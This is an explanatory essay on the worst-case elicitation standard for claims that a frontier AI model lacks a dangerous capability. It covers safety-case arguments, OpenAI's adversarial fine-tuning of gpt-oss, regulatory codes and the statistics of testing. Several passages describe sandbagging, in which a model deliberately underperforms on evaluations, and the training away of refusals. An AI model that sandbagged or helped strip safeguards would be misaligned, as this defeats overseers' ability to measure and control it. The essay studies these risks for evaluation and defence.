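# The costs of a worst-case standard for claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

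## What it means to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as talking an amateur through making a known pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. When a model fails such tests, its developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability, so it does not much matter who uses it or what they ask. The strength of this argument depends on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. A worst-case standard requires them to try as hard as the most capable attacker who might plausibly get hold of the model, with that attacker's prompts, tools and further training. Critics object that hardly any frontier model can still meet the standard, and that trying to meet it is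 a heavy burden on developers. Defenders reply that a weaker test does not support the claim that a model lacks the capability.

A claim that an AI model cannot do something dangerous is usually part of a safety case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry have long written safety cases, and Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they now feature in the safety policies of leading AI developers. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a specification, but no one specifies in advance what a large model will be able to do. Lee and colleagues stress that training produces a model's abilities and developers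 discover them afterwards. A claim that a model lacks some ability therefore depends almost entirely on someone having looked for it.

### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could use in a safety case into four types, and later work has kept its names for them. It compares the AI system to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm even without safeguards, like a robber who is an infant and cannot walk yet. A control argument is that measures around the model, such as monitoring, stop it and its users from causing harm, as jail stops a robber who could otherwise steal the diamond. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well although it could do damage, like a robber who does not steal. A deference argument relies on the word of a credible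 AI adviser, which the paper compares to the head of the security service.

The inability argument needs six things to be true:

1. A red team, people who take the attacker's side, has listed ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for those plans, such that a model that cannot do the tasks cannot carry out the plans.
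3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the team has trained it further to pass them.
4. That further training reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the model has.
5. The model will stay unable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the people and models it stands in for.

Failing a proxy task is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing one does not establish that the model has it. A model that cannot answer basic questions about making a bioweapon presumably cannot coach a terrorist, but a model that can answer them may still be of little help. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) makes the same point about its hacking tests. A poor score strongly indicates that the model lacks skills it would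 need to carry out attacks on its own, while a good score does not guarantee that it is dangerous. A developer whose model passes the proxy tasks can no longer use them to argue that it is safe, even though it may not be dangerous.

To show that a model has a capability, testers only need to get it to succeed once. Showing that it lacks one is harder, because tests don't automatically reveal everything a model can do. Careful prompting can raise a model's score a great deal, and so can scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, plan and try again. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Clymer and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard for it: the testers perform the proxy tasks themselves and train the model to imitate them. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the capability, though the testers may have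 had too few examples, or the model may be able to do the task in a way they didn't demonstrate. A red team is also unlikely to find the best scaffolding that anyone will ever devise. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to leave a margin of safety by showing that the model fails at much easier versions of the task, so that scaffolding would have to improve a lot before it made the model dangerous.

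They rate the inability argument high on practicality and strength but low on scalability, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities as well. An inability argument can fail because the test is too strict, but it can also fail because the model really has become dangerous, and that second kind of failure should not count as a cost of the standard.

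### The same model, served and released

A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone who has them can run and retrain. A weights-level claim is about what the model can do no matter who has the weights. A deployment-specific argument holds only when the developer serves the model in a specified way and with specific safeguards.

A company that serves a model through its own interface can filter requests, close accounts or switch the model off, and it can argue for safety on those grounds, provided that nobody steals the weights. Once the weights are available for download, anyone with the hardware can run the model privately and train it further, so the argument can no longer rely on those controls. Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters from the French company Mistral AI, went from the first situation to the second within a month. As news.at reports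 in *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral opened the model as a preview through its own interface on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral's licence permits both private use and further training.

Mistral also reports that the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks. That figure is relevant evidence for a served model but much weaker evidence for a downloaded one, since whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this to gpt-oss, the company's own open-weight model. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and its scores on general benchmarks held up.

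OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, to support a weights-level claim, the company trained the larger of the two models to be as harmful as it could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even this version stayed below the level OpenAI calls "High". METR (2025), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the test's method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

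### Why such a claim invites the hardest test

A claim that a model is not dangerous in anyone's hands has to hold for the most capable people who might get it, so testing it requires worst-case elicitation. A developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. OpenAI says of gpt-oss that determined attackers could retrain it after release, and that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the risks of open-weight models as spreading across borders irreversibly and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. A developer whose closed model is stolen has much the same problem, at least with the thief, which is why Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition of every control argument.

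Retraining can change a result completely. On one of the biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran, a set of long free-response questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the human experts. Testing only the released version would have produced a zero that reflected refusal, not a lack of knowledge. But on a test of debugging laboratory protocols, the model stayed well below the experts even though the team had built training data for that weakness. An argument that a model lacks a capability needs a result like this second one, which the team could get only by trying to make the model succeed.

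A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, a behavior called sandbagging that Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. The main remedy they describe is to train the model on examples of good performance drawn from the same pool as the test questions, which should make it very hard for the model to keep underperforming. This works most cleanly for multiple-choice questions. In a task with many steps, the model's earlier actions lead it into situations unlike the training examples, and a capable model might notice the difference and resume underperforming. Whether advanced models could do this was an open question when Balesni and colleagues wrote.

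Balesni and colleagues also point out that elicitation often gets stronger as more resources go into it, so informative tests are much slower and more expensive than uninformative ones.

### From a risk model to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out a full inability argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their template breaks the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support each one.

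A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous starts with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software vulnerabilities to attack critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person's skill to that of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to examine at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a model unable to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones.

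The developer then turns each risk model into proxy tasks. For hacking, these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player searches a prepared system for a hidden string of characters. A computer can grade them by checking whether the player found the string. One set of challenges covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The score that counts as apprentice level should ideally come from experiments in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search to help them.

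The testers run the model on these tasks in one or more setups. It may work alone, with some human oversight, or as an assistant to non-experts. The lowest-level claim in the argument is a modest one that an outsider could check, such as that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability-discovery tasks. The developer must also show that the testers did not under-elicit the model, whether through too little effort or because the model was sandbagging. The template requires less elicitation effort when the attacker in the risk model is less sophisticated.

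Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they leave some links in their template as assumptions without evidence, including the assumption that weak effort by testers and sandbagging are the only important ways a test can understate a model's capabilities. For kinds of attack nobody has imagined yet, the template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They concede that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open-source model, so this part of the inability case depends on how the model is deployed. In 2024 they thought frontier models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, a view that now looks dated. Two years later, the Singapore Consensus lists among its priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful capabilities.

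### Thresholds, and two ways to be wrong

Developers use a capability threshold to decide whether a model passes or fails. The threshold is a described level of ability at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology when it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that lets them create known biological threats.

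A developer can misjudge on either side of such a line. If OpenAI had classed gpt-oss as High and withheld the weights, although the model could not in fact have helped any novice get further, that would have been a false positive. Balesni and colleagues give an example of a false negative, in which a model with "very high risk" hacking abilities underperforms on purpose and its developer rates it "medium risk".

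Both mistakes become more likely as models improve. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a plain-language account of the hacking template, warns that confidence in an inability argument should decrease as test results approach the threshold. The institute thinks the argument can be enough by itself when results are further below the threshold, but that developers will need something more when results are close to it.

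Critics make three complaints about worst-case testing, the first of which is that it produces false positives. A tester can always imagine a better prompt or a longer training run, so a developer who must rule them all out ends up treating harmless models as dangerous. The second complaint is that every further round of elicitation takes skilled people, computing time and weeks before a release, which a safety team could have spent on something else. The third is that strictness pushes developers to stop arguing that the model is incapable and defend only the safeguards around it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), for example, adapts an inability case from Google DeepMind to a company it calls RobotCorp. It finds many objections that would be fatal to an inability argument alone, relies on control mechanisms instead and sees a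 strong case for cutting the inability branch altogether. This move does not avoid the problem entirely, because the AI Security Institute expects that arguments from safeguards will usually still rely on some claim about what the model cannot do.

How serious these costs are depends on whether a frontier model can still meet a worst-case standard for any dangerous capability worth testing. The critics tend to treat this factual question as settled.

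## Choosing whose best effort the tests must match

Before testing a frontier model against the worst case, someone has to decide what the worst case is. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave the attacker undefined or define one inconsistently. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing starts, much as medical researchers write down how they will analyse a trial before they see its data. Without this description, two developers could both report that a model failed a worst-case test when one had imitated a student with a web browser and the other a government laboratory.

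### How much effort an attacker could make

Many methods can improve a model's performance after training, from careful prompts to external tools, as the AI Security Institute notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Someone who can retrain the model has more options. The methods below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

Plain prompting takes no special skill, since anyone who can use the released model can ask a question, rephrase it, or copy a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's refusals). A test that uses only plain prompting shows what the model will do for an ordinary user, but misses any knowledge hidden by its refusals. The gpt-oss score of zero on the free-response biology questions came from a test of this kind.

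Tools and scaffolds, such as a browser or a terminal for the model to use, take a competent programmer to set up. Better scaffolds keep appearing, which is a problem for testers. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought, or having a model reason step by step, which made existing models substantially more capable. A claim that testers have checked with today's tools covers people who use the released model with those tools, but not people who alter the model.

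The simplest alteration is to train the model not to refuse, which produces what developers call a helpful-only version. Wallace and colleagues needed only mild adjustments to their training settings to make one from gpt-oss. People who can't do this themselves can download public "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. Closed models can be vulnerable too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of Llama-2, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI serves through an interface. A company that sells fine-tuning access therefore has to assume that its customers can make a helpful-only version. Tests on such a version measure what the model can already do, but not what it could learn with a little more training.

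Supervised fine-tuning provides some of that training. The worked examples it needs are hard to get, because someone who can do the task, or something close to it, has to write them. Wallace and colleagues remark that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology datasets. Fine-tuning can also bring back abilities that a developer tried to leave out. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, excluded some training data that people could use for harm as well as for research. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may still be able to recover the missing abilities by fine-tuning. The researchers also tried a linear probe, a simple predictor that reads the model's internal activity, without any further training of the model. With the probe, they could predict virulence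 and the effects of mutations about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data.

Reinforcement learning can find methods that nobody wrote an example of, because the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Doing this well on a large model takes expensive computing, skilled engineers, and training software that the leading companies mostly keep to themselves, so few outsiders could match a developer using its own methods. Even a test of this kind leaves out attackers who extend the model's basic training on large amounts of new text. Clymer and colleagues also consider a failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a failure after supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly push a model to explore intelligently. If the model never succeeds, the training has nothing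 to strengthen, although the model might have managed the task had someone shown it how, so a careful tester would use both methods.

Finally, attackers may one day use methods that nobody has invented yet. Testers can't run these, so they can only allow for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required the company's researchers to forecast informally how far better training and elicitation would raise a model's scores before the next full round of tests. Forecasting only as far as the next round makes sense for a model that the company still controls, but a forecast for released weights would have to cover as long as people use the model.

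People who hold the weights can also do things that don't fit this order. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists steering (pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), editing the weights directly, merging the model with others, and distillation (training another model on its output). It recommends that developers consider the full range of modified versions that others might make. Ordinary tests, which grade a model's answers to prompts, set only a lower bound on what those versions could do.

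### Realistic limits

Any usable worst-case standard has to limit the attacker's resources, and the disagreement is over where to set that limit. With unlimited money, data and time, an attacker could keep training any large set of weights until it became a different and dangerous model, so no model could pass the test. The result would reflect the attacker's resources and reveal almost nothing about the model being tested. It would also matter little, since someone who can build a frontier model from scratch gains little from obtaining a weaker one.

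Clymer and colleagues set the standard by the people the red team stands in for. They accept that a red team will inevitably miss some ways of causing harm, but the developer has to show that the team is "sufficiently competitive" with bad actors at finding and carrying out harmful strategies. The developer must first work out who those actors are, what resources they probably have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. It must then give reasons why the gap between the team and its rivals is too small to matter, though the team doesn't have to be the best in the world. It might argue that scaffolds won't improve enough to make the model dangerous, or promise to watch for improvements and reassess. Clymer and colleagues allow the second option only if the weights are secure, because the developer must be able to take the model out of service. They also count the model itself as a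 possible rival, since a capable system might devise a plan that the red team hadn't considered, and they suggest testing its ability to plan.

Anthropic's 2025 policy is a detailed example of a realistic limit. The company had to show that its researchers, with enough resources to extrapolate to "realistic attackers", could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The policy assumed that attackers could jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so it required tests on versions without the safety training that might hide an ability. Researchers also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and at a minimum had to train the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

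The same policy excluded some attackers. It required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or building large custom infrastructure. Reinforcement learning with a leading company's secret methods falls outside that definition. Anthropic left some headroom in case someone stole the model or modified it through the company's own fine-tuning product in the months after testing, but it conceded that estimating such effects was very difficult.

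For a served model, it is reasonable to match the test to the person who would do the harm, as Goemans and colleagues do in their template for hacking. This is much less reasonable for released weights. A novice who could never fine-tune a model can download one that an expert has tuned, so the relevant effort is that of the most capable person willing to share the result. The novice's own skill matters only when they try to use the tuned model. Wallace and colleagues took a similar view when they treated their expert-built datasets as helpful for estimating the upper bound on what a novice could gain.

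### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported the test that OpenAI had run before releasing the weights of gpt-oss. They imitated an attacker who had technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning and strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and who could collect data on harmful tasks. This attacker could spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This description covers most of what Zhang would want to know about skill, infrastructure and money, but not how long the attacker would keep trying. The team used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They tested biology and hacking but not AI self-improvement, the third danger in OpenAI's policy, because they judged that the model was not close to the threshold and that a little more training was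 unlikely to change this.

For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, because browsing had raised scores in earlier work. The training data combined public biology datasets, OpenAI's internal ones, data from its Deep Research browsing product, and data that taught the model not to refuse. In early runs, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team therefore used o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, to insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

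The training substantially raised many of the biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it knew more or reasoned better. The model overtook the expert baseline on the free-response questions, where experts scored only about 20 per cent, but fell short of it on protocol debugging, where they scored 54 per cent. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help.

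Wallace and colleagues then compared the tuned model with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. On four further tests, which the team ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open-weight model, even when R1 had a browser.

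The gains in hacking were small. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, college and unclassified levels, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. The researchers also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes several steps, and rated four of them easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent on these unless the testers gave it hints.

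Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for this. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The tuned model didn't try the browser in 74 per cent of attempts. Most of its failures were general ones, such as mismanaging its time, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. The team then tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and a scaffold that had the model choose among several possible next steps. These methods and repeated attempts each raised scores by no more than four percentage points, and none would have brought the model up to o3's level.

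A patient attacker could simply try again many more times. To estimate how many attempts it would take, the team fitted a curve to the results it had:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\cdot\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is its chance of success on one attempt, and α adjusts for the similarity between repeated attempts. It is 1 if the attempts are independent, and the smaller it is, the less each further attempt adds. On the fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. Wallace and colleagues call the method naive, and it extrapolates a long way. They think a well-resourced attacker working in private, for instance searching open-source code for weaknesses, might be able to make that many attempts. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live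 system would probably be put off.

They also list ways in which they might have underestimated the model:

- Their training sets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. They had many cryptography challenges, for example, but no real vulnerabilities of the kind that software makers don't yet know about.
- Their scaffolds were basic. Other researchers have had better results with systems that keep track of progress and hand tasks to subordinate agents.
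- They didn't extend the model's basic training, for instance by putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out as hazardous. They did find that gpt-oss knew about as much biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model for which the company had not thinned out the biology data, and took this as a hint that such an attack might bring no quick gains.

The measurements were also noisy, with some margins of error several percentage points wide. The team lacked the capacity to fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That error makes gpt-oss appear to add more danger than it did, which is safer than the opposite error. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision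 to release the weights.

The test is evidence against the complaint that worst-case testing has made inability claims impossible. OpenAI set a demanding but limited standard and concluded that its model met it. The hacking result is more convincing than the biology result, because even after several kinds of training the model failed tasks that a professional could do. In biology the model beat the experts on some of the proxy tasks, so OpenAI couldn't simply argue that it had failed them. The biology argument depends heavily on the comparison with o3, and therefore on whether OpenAI was right to place o3 below the threshold.

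The gpt-oss case is weaker evidence about frontier models, because gpt-oss was not one. When OpenAI ran the test, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. However careful its elicitation, the company could not have made the same claim about a model that really had the ability. Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level. They also warned against relying only on comparisons with models already available, since a series of releases could bring open-weight models to the threshold without any single one making a clear jump.

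Other researchers have since recommended this kind of test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release".

### What regulators and developers require

The European Union has written the matched attacker into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the drafting chairs assumed there were 5 to 15 of them. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,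 considered the safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Companies that sign the Code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, for example by fine-tuning it and by adjusting computing time, scaffolds and tools. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario, as well as the setups in which ordinary customers will use the model.

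The effort the Code requires therefore depends on the scenario being tested. Matching amateurs who use a served model might take little more than good prompts, tools and a version that doesn't refuse, although the requirement to be state of the art calls for more. Matching a well-funded team that has the weights would take serious fine-tuning and perhaps reinforcement learning. Some of the wording suggests a realistic limit. The Code defines elicitation as work to measure the abilities that "can likely be attained", and one of its recitals allows a less advanced method where that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

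The Code describes the outside groups that might break into a company as about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to a million euros. Its elicitation rules give no comparable figures for the attacker whose effort testers must match, so a company can choose a weak one. Testers should normally get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power and enough time. The Code's example of enough time is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, while an attacker who has downloaded the weights can take years.

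Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set numerical rules, such as using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general duty to match the efforts it expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods go out of date and the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

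The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no separate elicitation standard. It requires regular risk reports and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that particular groups, which Anthropic names for each threshold, won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known chemical and biological weapons, the groups are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The second description would justify fine-tuning by specialists, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders have to infer the level of effort from each report.

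Developers' published accounts of their tests are uneven. In *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared eight companies' reports with the Code's elicitation rule. The right-hand column below shows where its findings fall on the scale of attacker effort.

| Model | Elicitation that the developer reported | Highest level of effort |
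|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Extended reasoning, repeated attempts, revised prompts, tools and scaffolds; a helpful-only version in tests on weapons such as biological ones | Version trained not to refuse |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges, tools, scaffolds, and extra training such as helpful-only versions, without saying which tests used the scaffolds and training | Version trained not to refuse, on some tests |
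| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Scaffolds, tools, prompts over several turns, and 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tests | Tools and scaffolds |
| Llama 4 (Meta), Grok-4 (xAI), R1 (DeepSeek), GLM-4.6 (Z.ai), Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | None mentioned | Unknown |

These companies may have done more than they published, and the table covers models from 2025, but it lists no case of a company training a model to be better at a dangerous task, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. That is somewhat excusable for a model that users reach only through the company's servers, provided that the company protects the weights and doesn't sell unrestricted fine-tuning. But DeepSeek released the weights of R1, so users could do everything that DeepSeek's report didn't mention.

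## Working out how much testing a negative result needs

Once testers have decided whose effort to match, they must decide how many failures they need to see before concluding that a model can't do a task. One failure is weak evidence of that, although one success is enough to show that the model can. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) has an example from a related kind of test, which checks whether an AI agent does irreversible damage while carrying out an ordinary job. On one task, the most capable model in the study did such damage in 5 of 32 runs and finished the job properly in the other 27. An auditor who watched only one run would have had an 84 per cent chance of missing the fault.

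### The price of a clean sheet

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on every attempt, and that no attempt affects another. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have seen only failures can exclude a given success rate with 95 per cent confidence if a model with that rate would fail so consistently no more than one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

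So 29 attempts without a success exclude a success rate of 10 per cent, 299 exclude 1 per cent and 2,995 exclude 0.1 per cent. A hypothetical price for one attempt at a long hacking or research task is 100 US dollars, including grading. That is modest next to what developers spend on agents for their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of agents a day in October, at list prices.

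| Success rate to exclude | Clean attempts needed | Cost in dollars, at 100 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

These costs are for one task, one model and one way of eliciting the capability. Showing that a capability is present is cheaper. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, testers will see their first success after 100 attempts on average, at a cost of 10,000 dollars, and can stop there. A developer whose model lacks the capability has to pay for all 299 attempts.

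The more often an attacker can try, the lower the success rate that testers need to rule out. An attacker who makes the 367 attempts that Wallace and colleagues estimated for gpt-oss, with a 1 per cent chance each time, is 97.5 per cent likely to succeed at least once. With a 0.1 per cent chance each time, the figure is still 31 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that such an attacker has at most a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, testers need a little over 28 test attempts with no successes for each attempt the attacker can make. For 367 attempts, that comes to about 10,400 test attempts, which would cost just over a million dollars for a single task. Testers need far fewer when the attacker can't easily retry because each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory or alerts the victim.

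Evaluators often run far fewer attempts than this. METR (2026) typically gives a model eight attempts at each task in the suite it uses to measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete. That is reasonable for an average over some 230 tasks, but eight failures at one task exclude only success rates above about 31 per cent.

### Stopping early

Testers can save attempts by checking the results as they come in. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi formally test a claim of absence by checking whether the model's true success rate is below a threshold, given the number of attempts and successes. They use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for inspecting manufactured goods. They report that it needs up to 40 per cent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent, with the same guarantees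 against error.

Before starting, the testers choose the success rate they want to exclude and a lower one they would accept as harmless. After every attempt, they update a ratio that measures how well the lower rate explains the results so far compared with the higher one. If the ratio rises above an upper limit, they stop and conclude that the capability is absent. If it falls below a lower limit, they stop and give up the claim. Otherwise they continue.

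For example, suppose the testers want to exclude a success rate of 1 per cent and would accept 0.1 per cent. They allow a 5 per cent risk of wrongly clearing a model at the higher rate and a 10 per cent risk of failing to clear one at the lower rate. Each failure then raises the likelihood ratio by about 0.9 per cent, and each success divides it by ten. The testers can conclude that the capability is absent when the ratio reaches 18, which takes 320 failures in a row. A success in the first few attempts, or two within the first 260 or so, ends the test without clearing the model. A single later success postpones clearance to attempt 575. The smallest test of fixed size that keeps both risks within these limits takes 473 attempts and tolerates one success, so using the ratio clears a model that never succeeds with about a third fewer attempts.

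This saving is limited, because no schedule of checks can exclude a 1 per cent success rate at 95 per cent confidence with fewer than 299 attempts, all of them failures. The method therefore mainly helps testers who want to allow for an occasional fluke success. Testers also can't discard a series that contains a success and start counting again. A model with a 1 per cent success rate fails all 299 attempts about 5 per cent of the time, so a developer who kept restarting would have about an even chance of getting a series with no successes by the fourteenth.

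Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning that the researchers had run too few trials to support the thresholds their policy claims implied. Those evaluations needed more trials, which supports the argument for strict testing.

### Ten capabilities at once

Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and researchers often make each test stricter when they run many. Whether developers should do the same depends on what they intend to claim.

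Suppose a developer wants to make a single claim, that a model has none of ten capabilities at a success rate of 1 per cent or more. It will make the claim only if the model fails every attempt at all ten. If the model does have one of the capabilities at that rate, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing all 299 attempts at it. The developer's chance of making a false claim is therefore at most 5 per cent, and testing the other nine capabilities can't raise it. So 299 attempts per capability are enough, without a correction for multiple tests.

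A report that makes a separate claim about each of ten capabilities needs more testing, because readers may rely on any one of the claims. If the model succeeded in exactly 1 per cent of attempts on each capability, the chance of at least one false claim would be about 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent risk by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 attempts per capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out this correction and the less severe Simes correction for testing several capabilities together.

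At 100 dollars an attempt, the Bonferroni correction adds 229,000 dollars across the ten capabilities. The correction does nothing to help support the single claim, so a developer making only that claim can avoid this cost of strict testing.

The same correction can make a test less strict when researchers are looking for harm instead of trying to exclude it. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with or without a model's help, and researchers look for a significant difference. A Bonferroni correction makes a real difference harder to detect, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that such stringent corrections can hide real risks. It also objects to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small study will often find none. Researchers should instead run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can show that any effect is smaller than a limit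 set in advance. Showing this usually requires more participants.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief on a fixed testing budget. The calculation compares an elevated rate of harmful outputs, *p*ᵤ, with a lower rate that would be acceptable, *p*ₛ. If none of *n* independent prompts produces harm, the odds that the model has the elevated rate are multiplied by

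$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

The closer this factor is to one, the weaker the evidence. Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If the question is whether a model produces harm 0.1 per cent of the time or half as often, a run with no harmful responses to any of the 520 prompts gives a factor of 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 43 per cent. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the same result divides the odds by almost 14, and that person would put the chance of the higher rate at about 7 per cent. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks work well for common harms and badly for rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

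For any budget there is a harm rate below which a clean benchmark can't help enough. If *N* is the largest number of prompts that testers can afford, *r* is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one, and τ is the factor by which they want to multiply the odds, the boundary is approximately

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

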